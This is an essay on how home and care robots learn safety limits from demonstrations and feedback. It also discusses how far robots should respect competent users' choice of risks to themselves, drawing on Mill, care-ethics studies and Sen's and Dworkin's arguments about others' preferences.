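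| Method | Broke the speed limit | Broke the distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts a penalty from the reward for behaviour unlike the demonstrations | 14% | 19% |
| Learns a range of possible constraints and obeys all those it samples | 24% | 31% |
| Extends Scobee and Sastry's method | 31% | 41% |
| Trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from other behaviour | 33% | 33% |

The method with the fewest violations also drove much worse. It still broke the speed limit in about one drive in seven, so a maker couldn't rely on limits learned this way as the only protection for people on the road.

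The benchmark also included demonstrations that broke the limit. In a simulated robot task, the learned policies broke the limit more often as the share of such demonstrations rose from 20% to 50% and then 80%. The extension of Scobee and Sastry's method performed best, although it also became much worse at 80%. A network with scores between 0 and 1 can therefore tolerate an occasional reckless trip. But if everyone in a household usually hurries past the child, the robot will learn that hurrying is allowed.

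Better data would help, but people can't safely demonstrate what not to do. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) suggest asking people for situations that are close to dangerous, such as a car near an obstacle, and treating those as off limits. They generated their own examples with code instead of asking people. In a simulated drone task, the collision rate fell from 61% to 31%, which is still far too high. Researchers are also trying to learn limits without such examples, as in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026).

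### Asking which trips were safe

Judging a trip is easier than demonstrating one. In preference-based constraint inference, people say which of two recorded trips is safer and label each trip safe or unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses these answers to learn a score for how unsafe each trip is, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The robot then maximizes its reward while keeping the average score at or below zero.

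The Bradley–Terry model can learn such a cost, but it tends to underestimate the cost of disasters. Suppose nine trips in ten are 1 point below the true limit and the tenth is 30 points above it. The average trip is then (−9 + 30)/10 = 2.1 points above the limit. Now suppose the learned cost ranks and labels every trip correctly but puts the bad trip only 3 points above the limit. The average becomes (−9 + 3)/10 = −0.6, or 0.6 points below the limit, so the robot treats an unsafe policy as safe. Li and colleagues argue that this error is common because real costs have a long tail. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is often in a bad position to avoid the next.

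Li and colleagues' main remedy is a dead zone, a margin δ that the cost of an unsafe trip has to exceed. The standard model gives the probability of an "unsafe" label for a trip with cost C as 1 / (1 + exp(−C)). They replace C with C − δ for unsafe trips. When δ is 1, an unsafe trip with a cost of 1 has a predicted probability of 50% instead of 73%, so training pushes its cost higher. They also add a term that rewards the program for giving different trips clearly different costs, since a robot learns little from a cost that hardly varies.

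People do most of the labelling before the robot starts to learn its task. During training, they label a smaller number of new trips, and the program adjusts δ until the share of trips it predicts to be unsafe matches the share people label unsafe.

Li and colleagues compared their method with the standard Bradley–Terry model, with a method that learns a yes-or-no cost, and with a robot that knew the true limit. The table shows the average number of collisions per run in three simulated navigation tasks.

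| Task | Collisions allowed | Knows the limit | Dead zone | Standard model | Yes-or-no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

Only the dead-zone method stayed within the limit and still did the tasks reasonably well. The yes-or-no cost made the robot so cautious that it earned about a quarter of the dead-zone method's reward in the first task and a negative reward in the third. In the third task, the standard model was slightly better than the dead-zone method at telling safe trips from unsafe ones (82% against 80%), but its robot exceeded the limit by 27%. A maker who checked only how often a learned cost matched people's labels could therefore choose the more dangerous method.

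The dead-zone method also kept within the limit in two simulated driving tasks. But a program rather than a person labelled all of these trips, using the true costs, and Li and colleagues assume that the feedback contains no mistakes. Their method used 20,000 labels per task, which would take a person about 56 hours at ten seconds each. That is far too long for one household, though a maker could pay people to do it once for all its robots.

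The limit a robot learns also depends on who gives the answers. A user who doesn't mind the danger to a child may label fast trips past the child as safe, and the robot will learn a limit that allows those trips.

### Prohibition, dislike or habit

Even with perfect records of what people do, a robot can't fully determine why they do it. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. This reduces needless prohibitions but doesn't show whether the remaining ones are real.

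In the play-area example, the user may avoid the route for at least three reasons. Each reason leads to the same ten trips, but the consequences differ when the situation or the user changes.

| Why the user avoids the play area | What the user would do if it became much quicker | What a new user's robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| They think crossing it is wrong | Still avoid it | Avoid it |
| They strongly dislike crossing it | Cross it if the gain is large enough | Learn the new user's own preference |
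| They have always gone another way | Probably switch once they notice | Ignore the old pattern |

An example in Liu and colleagues' survey shows why it matters whether a robot learns a constraint or a penalty. Suppose a user always takes the hall route, worth 9 points, instead of the play-area route, worth 10. The robot can explain this with a constraint against crossing the play area or with a 1.5-point penalty for crossing it. Both give the same behaviour for this user, because the penalty lowers the play-area route to 8.5 points. But if a more impatient user values the hall route at only 8, a robot with the penalty crosses the play area, while one with the constraint still takes the hall.

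If the first user was protecting a child, the penalty fails as soon as the robot gets a new user. If the first user merely disliked stepping over toys, the constraint imposes one person's taste on another. Some true prohibitions shouldn't carry over either. If a user forbids pork in the kitchen for religious reasons, the robot has no reason to enforce that on the next owner.

A robot that learns limits by watching people can also wrongly learn that something is forbidden when the person was simply unable to do it. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint deliberately covers both cases. For example, a car may never exceed 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. In a home, a user in a wheelchair will never take a route with a step, but a robot that can climb the step doesn't need to avoid it.

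A robot could narrow down the reasons by choosing which demonstrations to ask for. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes picking the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. The robot might ask for a trip where crossing the play area is by far the quickest route. If the user still goes round, habit becomes less likely and a mild dislike can be ruled out, but a very strong dislike can't. Asking the user why they avoid the play area would often be easier. The answer might be untrue or incomplete, but it could distinguish between explanations that thousands of trips would not.

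### Learning from many people

If people with very different preferences all avoid the same thing, personal taste is less likely to be the reason. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to separate shared constraints from individual preferences without knowing the preferences in advance.

Researchers simulated two kinds of traveller on a small grid. One liked walking on grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The program received 20 trips, ten of each kind, in random order and without labels. It estimated which trips belonged together and what each group liked, then looked for unvisited squares that, if forbidden, would make the whole set of trips more likely. It repeated these steps as its estimates improved.

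The program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither traveller had any reason to visit. In a home, a robot might learn not to enter a spare room only because nobody had needed anything from that room.

This method, like Scobee and Sastry's, considers only places that nobody has visited as possible limits, so adding people provides more information but also makes the method more likely to miss a real limit. Suppose a maker wants to learn a general rule against crossing play areas, and each household has a 1% chance of recording at least one crossing. With 100 households, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The maker would need a method that tolerates some violations, and would have to decide how many people can break a rule before the method discards it.

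According to Liu and colleagues' survey, Lindner and colleagues set limits without estimating anyone's reward. They assume that the demonstrated behaviours are safe and allow the robot to use only mixtures of them. If one person passes the child at an average of 0.4 m/s and another at 0.8 m/s, the robot may average 0.6 m/s but not 1.2 m/s. This protects the child well as long as every demonstrator is careful. But if one passes at 1.5 m/s, that speed becomes acceptable for everyone's robot. The robot also treats anything unfamiliar as unsafe, so it may perform badly on a new task.

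People may also follow different constraints. The survey describes a method by Qiao and colleagues that groups demonstrations by the kind of person who produced them and learns separate constraints for each group. This makes sense for limits such as how close a robot may come to someone who dislikes being touched, but it would be a mistake for limits that protect third parties, because the method would learn an unsafe limit from a group of reckless users.

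All these methods can learn only the limits that people already observe. If almost every driver exceeds the speed limit on some road, their recordings contain no evidence of the legal limit, and adding recordings from more drivers won't provide it. Learned limits are therefore most useful for filling gaps in a maker's rules, such as where children play in a particular house. They are a poor replacement for rules that many people break.

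### A user's own sense of safety

Some limits should depend on the person, including those based on perceived safety. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels, which can differ from how likely they are to get hurt. A robot arm that reliably stops 10 cm from someone's face may never touch them but still be unbearable to work with.

*User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) proposes a safety filter specific to each user. The user labels examples of the robot's behaviour as safe, unsafe or risky, and a program learns the filter from these labels. The robot applies this filter alongside the ordinary ones that prevent collisions and injuries. A multi-purpose robot would need a separate filter for each task, since someone may be happy for a robot arm to wipe a table but not to pour water near them.

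Prabhakar and Billard expect people to become more tolerant as they get used to a robot. In their example, a robot tosses objects to a user who at first accepts only slow throws and later accepts fast ones too. The user only has to relabel earlier examples rather than start again, and the robot asks mainly about those near the boundary. The design is sensible, but the paper is a proposal and includes no experiments.

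Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, describe perceived safety with a single personal number, ρ. For a robot and a person moving towards each other, their formula is

score = ((d − s − 0.46) / 3.24)^ρ

Here d is the distance in metres and s is the robot's stopping distance. The score runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. The smallest allowed gap is 0.46 m, and 3.24 m is the difference between this and a comfortable distance of 3.7 m.

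The researchers estimated ρ for 61 people, mostly students, in a simulated medical evacuation. A wheeled robot drove an 11 m route to collect a casualty and take them to an ambulance point. Thirty-one participants played casualties and rode on the robot, while 30 watched as bystanders. Each person took part in six trials, at speeds from 0.3 to 0.75 m/s, and rated how safe they felt.

The table shows what different values of ρ would mean for a robot that approaches at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s².

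| Participant | ρ | Score at 2 m | Distance at which the score is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average casualty | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.88 m |
| Average bystander | 0.97 | 0.45 | 2.17 m |
| Bystander with the highest ρ | 2.87 | 0.09 | 3.13 m |

For all three, the score reaches zero at about 0.59 m. A maker could therefore personalize comfort by using ρ to set when the robot starts to slow down or keep its distance, without changing the minimum gap. Pandey and colleagues haven't tested this. They calculated each person's ρ after the experiment, so it never affected how the robot moved.

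ρ may also not measure what they want it to. They interpret the casualties' lower ρ values as a sign that these participants felt safer and were more comfortable with a robot close to them. But the casualties gave lower ratings than the bystanders, 4.23 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale. The formula can produce this contradiction when the robot comes closer to one group than to the other. Suppose the part of the formula inside the brackets is 0.1 for a casualty, who gives a rating equivalent to 0.7. The best-fitting ρ is ln 0.7 / ln 0.1, or about 0.15. A bystander with a bracketed value of 0.7 and a rating equivalent to 0.8 feels safer but gets a higher ρ, about 0.63.

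The same problem affects the result on repeated exposure. Pandey and colleagues conclude from a drop in the calculated score, from 0.88 to 0.83, that casualties felt less safe in the second trial of each kind. Yet the casualties' own average rating rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, which fits Prabhakar and Billard's expectation better. Until researchers resolve such conflicts, a robot should give more weight to what people report than to a number inferred from their reports, and it should certainly not come closer to someone because their ρ is low.

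### Only ever more careful?

Prabhakar and Billard's filter adds to the robot's basic safety requirements and never replaces them. A maker could turn this into a general rule that users may teach the robot to be more careful than its factory limits but not less. For a speed limit, the rule is

speed limit in use = the lower of the maker's limit and the user's limit

If the maker's limit near children is 1 m/s, a user who prefers 0.6 m/s gets 0.6, and one who prefers 1.5 m/s gets 1.

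This tighten-only rule suits constraint inference because it limits the harm from mistakes. If the robot wrongly infers that a route is forbidden, the user waits a little longer for coffee. If it wrongly infers that a dangerous route is allowed, the maker's limit still applies. Neither a reckless trip through the play area nor a malicious user can remove a factory rule about children. The rule would also suit the many participants in driving studies who wanted a car to be more careful than they were.

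Under a strict version of this rule, users could only ever tighten limits, so every false prohibition would be permanent. A user who was nervous in the first week would have a slow robot for good. A robot that wrongly forbade 2% of its remaining floor each month would lose just over half the floor in three years. Users must be able to undo the limits they added, but the rule should still stop them from loosening the maker's limits.

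A deeper problem is that when more than one person is present, being more cautious around one can mean being less cautious around another. Suppose the user and a child stand on opposite sides of a corridor, 2 m apart, and the robot is 0.4 m wide. If it passes down the middle, each of them has 0.8 m of space. If the robot has been taught to stay 1.2 m from the user, who asked only for extra caution, the child has 0.4 m, half as much as before.

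Similar conflicts occur with other limits. A car that brakes hard at the slightest sign of a pedestrian is safer for the pedestrian but may cause the driver behind to crash into it. A robot that has learned a very gentle grip is pleasant to shake hands with, but it may drop the user's elderly father while helping him out of a chair. If the user has taught it never to enter an occupied bathroom, it may stay outside when the father falls in there. A hostile user could even exclude a disabled flatmate under the pretext of caution, by teaching the robot to keep so far away from them that it never helps them.

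The rule therefore needs to apply to each person separately. A robot should accept a new limit only if everyone else stays at least as safe as under the maker's settings. In the corridor, it could wait until the child has gone and then give the user the full 1.2 m. If it can't wait, it should drop the user's extra margin first, much as Silver and colleagues' feeding robot drops learned requirements when it can't meet them all. The robot would need to estimate the risk to each person, which is harder than comparing two numbers, and its estimates will sometimes be wrong. But without them, it can't tell whether a request for caution shifts the danger to someone else.

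The case for the rule is weakest when the user is the only person at risk. For example, a user who lives alone might want the robot to be less cautious and hand over tea hotter than the factory setting allows.

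## May users choose risks that fall only on themselves?

A user who lives alone and asks for hotter tea risks burning only their own mouth or lap. Philosophers have long argued over whether others may stop a competent adult from taking such a risk. The question matters especially in disability and elder care, where people who need help often lose the choice to take small risks that other adults take every day.

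### The harm principle and the dignity of risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. He considered the person's own good a good reason to warn or advise them, but not to compel them. Mill thought that people usually understand their own circumstances better than outsiders do, and that choosing one's own way of life has value even if someone else could have chosen a better one.

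Mill's example is a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the person doesn't know about the danger and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, since the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the person knows it, the bystander should let them cross. A robot could treat hot tea the same way, by telling a new user how hot it is before handing it over. However, Mill excluded children and others who still need someone to look after them, and many users of care robots need at least some looking after.

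The idea of dignity of risk extends the argument to those users. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, made the case for it in a 1972 essay. Unlike Mill, who worried mainly about the law and public opinion, Perske was concerned with kind people who control someone else's day. He argued that carers who remove every danger from someone's life also take away the chance to learn and to live as an adult among other adults. A protective robot could have the same effect.

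Suppose a powered wheelchair has a top speed of 6 km/h and its user wants to go 9 km/h on an empty path. A crash at the higher speed would have 2.25 times the energy, but joggers run that fast on the same path and nobody stops them. An older person might want a robot to stop reminding them to use their walking frame, and accept a higher chance of falling in return. In both cases, the user knows better than the maker how much the extra speed or the quiet is worth to them.

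The harm principle protects people from interference, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help them. A maker could therefore argue that refusing to build a robot that serves scalding tea doesn't restrict anyone's liberty. That is a fair reply to users who can make the tea themselves, but someone who can't lift a kettle has no other way to get it, so for them the refusal works much like a ban.

### The argument for older people's autonomy

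*Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) applies similar reasoning to robots for frail people who live alone and can make their own decisions. Sorell and Draper wrote it for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the mobile robot Care-O-bot to fetch things, give reminders and keep people company.

Their argument is that society should treat older and younger adults consistently. It lets a forgetful or unsteady 45-year-old make mistakes and live with the consequences. Treating a 75-year-old differently would be justified only if something about age made people less able to run their own lives. Stiff joints and ordinary forgetfulness don't justify it, because younger people who have them keep the right to decide. Cognitive impairment might, but many older people don't have it.

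Sorell and Draper want care robots to promote six values: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social contact. Autonomy means choosing one's own goals and how to pursue them, while independence means carrying out those choices without relying on others. Someone who can't reach the kitchen can still decide what to have for lunch. When the values conflict, Sorell and Draper would normally put autonomy first, even before safety, if the worst result is an injury the person can tolerate and survive. If someone would rather have bruises for a week than sit still or use a walking frame, the robot should let them get up and let them switch off its prompts to use the frame.

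This priority has limits. Sorell and Draper think a lifting robot should refuse if a user tells it to drop them from a balcony, because it couldn't tell whether the user was competent to make that request. They also expect a robot to abandon an activity if the user falls or their vital signs suddenly change, as a respectful human helper would.

The exception for serious harm could leave little of the rule. Sorell and Draper accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, and they ask for a high threshold so that caution doesn't leave users too little choice. But a 90-year-old who gets up without a frame could die in a fall, so a robot programmed to consider only the worst case would never allow it. The rule must also account for probability. Suppose each unaided rise carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious fall. At ten rises a day, the chance of at least one serious fall in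 a year is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)³⁶⁵⁰, or about 17%. A user may reasonably accept that risk, but they should know how large it is.

Another objection is that the argument neglects carers, who may give up a great deal for the person they look after. On this view, the more someone depends on others, the less freedom they should have to risk an injury that would make them more dependent. Sorell and Draper reply that autonomous older people don't necessarily overburden their carers, and that their robot is for people with only moderate disabilities. They put the burden of proof on carers who want a veto. This narrows the claim but doesn't fully answer the objection, since a fall can still leave a moderately disabled person's relatives with a lot of work.

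A choice can also reduce the user's freedom later. Someone who lets a robot fetch everything may lose the strength to walk to the kitchen. Sorell and Draper suggest settling such matters when the robot arrives, and say that a robot may decline tasks its user could reasonably do. If the user has agreed to this, the arrangement is like hiring a strict trainer. Without an agreement, the robot would override the user's current choice for the user's own good, which is hard to reconcile with putting autonomy first.

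### What users, relatives and carers want

The same two researchers, Draper and Sorell, later tested their priorities in 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK (*Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, 2016). Separate groups of older people, informal carers such as relatives, and professional carers discussed four invented cases.

In one case, Marie, a 78-year-old woman, has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. Her robot suggests several times a day that she walk to the window. She ignores it and tells her nurse that she is moving more. Participants generally liked reminders about medicine but were uneasy about a robot that repeatedly pressed her to walk. They thought it could encourage her up to a point, after which it had to respect her wishes. Many wanted a person to persuade her, because they doubted that a robot could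 negotiate.

Participants were less willing to defer to Louis, a 75-year-old who falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. After one fall he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law took turns looking after him for days. He still doesn't want the robot to alert them when he falls. The predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should call for help even if he objected. The usual compromise was to give him time to get up first and let him choose whom it called, but not let him switch the alert off completely.

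When persuasion failed, older people tended to think that the older person's wishes should prevail. Informal carers expected to give in eventually, while professionals were less willing to concede.

Participants were judging stories rather than living with a robot. Draper and Sorell had also designed the cases around their own six values, so it is less surprising that they found those values in the answers. The view about Louis is more informative because it limits the priority given to autonomy, although the researchers had already accepted that a robot might sometimes report a fall against its user's wishes.

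In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied a planned robot that would remind residents of a Swiss nursing home about therapy and walk them there. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants described what mattered at each stage and then picked the three most important values from 14 cards. The researchers also held two focus groups and, in one, demonstrated a real robot to the residents.

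Every group agreed that a resident who refuses therapy should have the final say. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person first. Opinions changed when residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone. Caregivers worried that some residents couldn't judge the danger, and one said that safety then comes first. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff, who could intervene. This would stop the robot from overruling residents, but their freedom would still depend on how staff responded.

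Participants mentioned autonomy much less often than competence, individuality, trust or safety. Zhong and Schmiedel attribute this to the task, in which a resident could fall at many points but autonomy came up mainly when someone refused therapy. The study included only five residents from one home, so it can't show what most older people want, but it suggests that people are more willing to respect a refusal whose harm builds up slowly than a choice that could cause a sudden accident.

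Preferences about monitoring also depend on a person's role. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study of a robot that filmed a bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff wanted it to stop filming when the older person asked, while caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job. Andriella and colleagues report that users' preferences for how much a robot should do on its own also vary with the task and context, so a single autonomy level for the whole robot would suit few of them.

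### What makes consent to a risk valid

Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, describe informed consent as adequate understanding followed by a voluntary choice. To understand a risk, a user needs to know what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the alternatives are. A robot that gave the risk of getting up without a frame as 1 in 20,000 would be accurate but misleading if the user planned to do it ten times a day.

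The user also needs the capacity to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, this means being able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that they lack it. Capacity depends on the decision, so someone who can't manage their savings may still be able to decide how hot they want their tea.

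Finally, the choice must be free from undue pressure. One professional carer in Draper and Sorell's study would have told Louis that he could get support at home only if he accepted the fall alerts. That might be an honest statement of what the carers could manage, but if refusing meant losing his home, his agreement would be weak evidence that he wanted the alerts. Pressure can also push people towards risk, for example if a relative who wants to visit less often urges them to do without help. A robot can also pressure a user by repeating a prompt until they give in.

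Some focus group participants thought that people who accept a robot also accept what it does. One older Dutch participant said, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house." This argument is reasonable for behaviour the user knew about, but much weaker for a robot that keeps learning, because nobody can describe on the first day everything it will do a year later.

A preference inferred from behaviour doesn't meet these conditions by itself. Suppose two people ignore every prompt to use their walking frames. One knows that the yearly risk of a serious fall is 17% and accepts it, while the other thinks it is 1%. Their behaviour is identical, so the robot learns the same preference from both. People who don't know that the robot learns from ignored prompts can't have meant to give it permission by ignoring them.

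Andriella and colleagues identify a related problem in robot studies, where participants usually agree to audio or video recording but may not know what the software will infer from it. Researchers sometimes withhold this information so that participants don't change their behaviour. Users of commercial robots may not know what is inferred either, and they lack the ethical oversight that covers studies.

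When a risk falls only on the user, it matters whether the user chose a setting or the robot learned it. A robot could reasonably become more careful because of what it observes, but it should become less careful only if the user explicitly chooses that. If a user keeps complaining that the tea is lukewarm, the robot could offer to serve it hotter and explain the danger of burns, but it shouldn't raise the temperature by itself. Even an explicit setting can be poor evidence of consent if the user pressed a button without reading the warning, so users facing serious risks need a real explanation and an easy way to change their minds.

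### When capacity varies from day to day

Dementia makes all of this harder. Drawing on their own work with caregivers and on earlier research, Kubota and colleagues point out that people with dementia can be lucid at some times and confused at others. Many experience sundowning, becoming more confused and agitated later in the day. Most preference-learning methods, however, assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay the same.

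Suppose someone asks to go out alone on two mornings out of ten, when they are usually lucid, and on eight evenings out of ten, when they are usually confused. Software that pools these requests would estimate that the person wants to go out alone half the time. Four-fifths of the requests would come in the evening, when the person is least able to judge the danger. Recording the time of day would help, but some people are confused in the morning and lucid at night. A robot also can't reliably tell from someone's face whether they are lucid, since Kubota and colleagues report that software for analysing faces is much less accurate for people with dementia than for other older adults.

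Andriella and colleagues' popsicle example comes from a real case that a caregiver described to Kubota and colleagues. The woman had dementia and cancer as well as diabetes. She was feeling ill and wanted to eat more than ten popsicles a day. They gave her joy but upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. Caregivers suggested that a robot could refuse her requests so they didn't have to.

If the robot always obeyed a user who asks for popsicles her diet forbids, it could make her ill. If it always enforced the diet, it would take away one of her pleasures. Kubota and colleagues discuss a third option, in which the robot explains why she can't have a popsicle now or changes the subject. A personalized robot might be especially good at this because it knows what else she enjoys. Kubota and colleagues acknowledge that this still restricts her autonomy. Steering her this way may also be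 harder for her to resist than a refusal, because she may not notice it.

Kubota and colleagues describe three sources of consent and report a proposal to combine them: the person's own agreement while they have capacity, instructions they gave in advance, and a decision by someone else on their behalf. Advance instructions can conflict with what the person wants now, and philosophers disagree about which should prevail. In the 1990s, Ronald Dworkin argued for following the wishes people formed while competent, while Rebecca Dresser gave more weight to their present interests. If the woman had once asked her family to keep her on a diabetic diet whatever happened, Dworkin's view would favour refusing the popsicles, while Dresser's would favour letting her have some, especially if she didn't have long enough to live to benefit much from the diet.

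The researchers also recommend ongoing consent, in which the robot asks again at intervals and treats signs of distress as a possible withdrawal of consent. This suits activities such as memory games, which can stop at any time without harm. It works less well for protection, because a reminder that keeps someone from leaving a pan on the stove may also distress them. In such cases the robot should call someone who knows the person, and it should still let the person make smaller decisions that day, such as what to eat for lunch.

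### When help weakens the user

A protective robot can also undermine the autonomy it is supposed to serve. Andriella and colleagues describe how this could happen without coercion. A robot that anticipates needs and finishes tasks may lead its user to leave more decisions to it and to lose confidence and eventually skills. If its model of the user underestimates their abilities, it will help too much from the start.

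Suppose a user makes six 20-metre round trips to the kitchen each day. If the robot takes over these trips, the user walks 120 metres less a day, or almost 44 kilometres less a year. The robot prevents falls on the way to the kitchen, but the user's legs may weaken, which makes falls elsewhere more likely. In the short run, the robot's maker would see a satisfied user and fewer accidents. Andriella and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether people keep their skills and confidence over time, as well as whether the robot completes its tasks. They also want a person to approve some kinds of unrequested help, such as unnecessary reminders.

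The danger is plausible, but the evidence from robots is limited. The review relies partly on research into AI in education and notes that robot researchers have mostly measured efficiency, engagement and short-term success. It does cite a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. Such attachment could comfort a person but become a serious problem when someone takes the robot away.

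Users may also choose to do less for themselves. A French professional carer in Draper and Sorell's study described clients who say they pay to have someone do things for them. The carer tells them they are paying for help doing those things. A competent user can reasonably reject that answer, but they should know what they may lose, and the robot should make it easy to take a task back.

### Is any risk purely one's own?

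Critics of the harm principle often reply that hardly any risk affects only one person. The wheelchair user on the empty path is taking a mostly private risk until a grandchild climbs onto their lap. The user's consent does not cover the child, so the chair could allow 9 km/h when the user is alone and return to 6 km/h when it carries a passenger.

Carers are a harder case, because an accident can affect them even when they aren't in it. When Louis lay on the floor for hours, his daughters-in-law lost days of their own time. In the Swiss nursing home, staff who search for a missing resident have less time for everyone else. The risk of going for a walk is therefore more personal for someone who lives alone than for a resident whose absence sets off a search.

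An injured person may also need an ambulance and a hospital bed, which other people help to pay for, but the same is true of skiers and motorcyclists. If any cost to the public were enough to override a choice, almost no choice would be left to the individual. Draper and Sorell think a welfare state may reasonably ask people to reduce the demands they make on it and on their carers. They add that any such limits should apply to everyone who is autonomous but dependent on others, whatever their age.

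Mill accepted that people who harm themselves also affect their families and society, but he thought this justified compulsion only when they broke a definite duty or created a definite risk of harm to others. He considered drunkenness a private matter for most people, but not for a police officer on duty. By this standard, the general cost of ambulances is a poor reason for a robot to overrule a competent user. A burden on particular relatives is a better reason to expect some compromise, especially if the user relies on them for daily help.

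A well-designed robot can often reduce that burden while leaving the user most of their freedom. If Louis falls once a week, a robot that sent an alert after every fall would call his daughters-in-law about 52 times a year. Suppose he gets up within ten minutes after 50 of those falls. A robot that waited ten minutes, as one Dutch professional suggested, would call them only twice. Louis could no longer choose never to alert anyone, but he could still get up by himself after most falls, and his family would know when he couldn't.

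## Which interests of other people should limit a user's preferences?

Most of what a robot does in a home or on a street affects someone besides its user. Flatmates, guests and neighbours may complain that the robot burned or woke them, or about how the user lives. The robot would be dangerous if it ignored all these complaints, but obeying them all would leave its user with almost nothing to decide.

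A useful test is whether a person would still have a complaint if they had no opinion about how the user ought to live. Someone who can't sleep or can't get out of the building would, because their own interests are at stake, while someone who only wants the user to live differently would not.

| Complaint | Would it remain? |
|---|---|
| The robot vacuums against my bedroom wall at 3 a.m. | Yes, the neighbour still wakes up |
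| It parks its trolley on my wheelchair ramp | Yes, the flatmate still can't get out |
| It recorded what I said at dinner | Yes, the guest still loses privacy, even without finding out |
| It cooks pork for the man next door | No |
| It helps my adult daughter dye her hair green | No |

The harm principle supports the same conclusion, but distress makes it harder to apply. The neighbour who objects to pork may be truly upset, and a robot that considers people's feelings would have to consider that distress too.

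### Why a robot can't count every wish

The economist Amartya Sen (1970) writes in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that if you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them even if most people would like to see white. It should also let you sleep on your back or your belly as you please. A robot that added up everyone's satisfaction would protect neither freedom. If the user gains 10 points from pink walls and each neighbour loses half a point, the robot would paint the walls white once there were 21 neighbours.

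Sen proved that the problem extends beyond adding up preferences. No rule for choosing between outcomes can meet two modest conditions whatever people happen to want. The first, which economists call the Pareto principle, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank it higher. The second is that at least two people must each have the final say over some private matter.

A shared robot could run into this problem over a steak. Ann, a vegetarian, most wants the robot to throw the steak away, but she would rather eat it herself than see Ben eat it. Ben most wants Ann to eat it. His second choice is to eat it himself, and his last is to throw it away, because he hates waste.

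| What the robot does | Ann's points | Ben's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the steak to Ann | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Throws it away | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Serves it to Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A robot can serve a steak to Ann, who is a vegetarian, serve it to Ben, or throw it away. Ann would rather see it thrown away than eat it, while Ben would rather eat it than see it thrown away. If each person decides whether they themselves eat meat, throwing the steak away beats serving Ann, and serving Ben beats throwing it away. But both would rather Ann ate it than Ben, so serving Ann beats serving Ben, and every option loses to another. A robot that simply adds up points for how highly each person ranks the options would serve the steak to Ann, even though she doesn't want to eat it.

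The conflict disappears if the robot considers only what each person wants on their own plate. Ben then gets the steak and Ann doesn't. Some defenders of Mill's liberalism keep more of the Pareto principle, applying it to the choice of general rights and to what people agree to under those rights. On their view, Ann could offer to eat the steak so she wouldn't have to watch Ben enjoy it, but the robot couldn't serve it to her just because her preferences suggest she would make that offer.

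Ronald Dworkin gave a more general reason to leave such wishes out. In his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*, he separated personal preferences, which are about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he wanted to ignore external preferences to avoid counting some people twice.

In a later essay, *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin illustrates this with Sarah, whom many people love and want to see favoured. In a shared house, Sarah might gain 5 points from an hour of the robot's help, while Tom would gain 8. If three other flatmates love Sarah and each gain 2 points from seeing her get the hour, her total rises to 11, and she gets the hour although Tom needs it more.

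The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preferences count twice here, and that ignoring Sarah's admirers fails to treat them as equals. Dworkin replied that preferences aren't like votes, because someone who reports a wish for Sarah's success still has all their other preferences counted, whereas someone who gives her their vote has none left. Leaving out that wish therefore doesn't reduce their share. This is a good answer for a shared robot, because the flatmates could still give Sarah some of their own robot time without reducing Tom's.

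Dworkin's main argument is that satisfying some preferences would undermine the reason for adding up preferences at all, which is that doing so treats everyone as equals. His example is a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews, and who therefore rejects that equality. Dworkin says the same of moral disapproval. He defends a right to moral independence, under which nobody should lose a liberty because others think their way of life ignoble. Under that right, the neighbour's distress about pork would not count, however strong it was.

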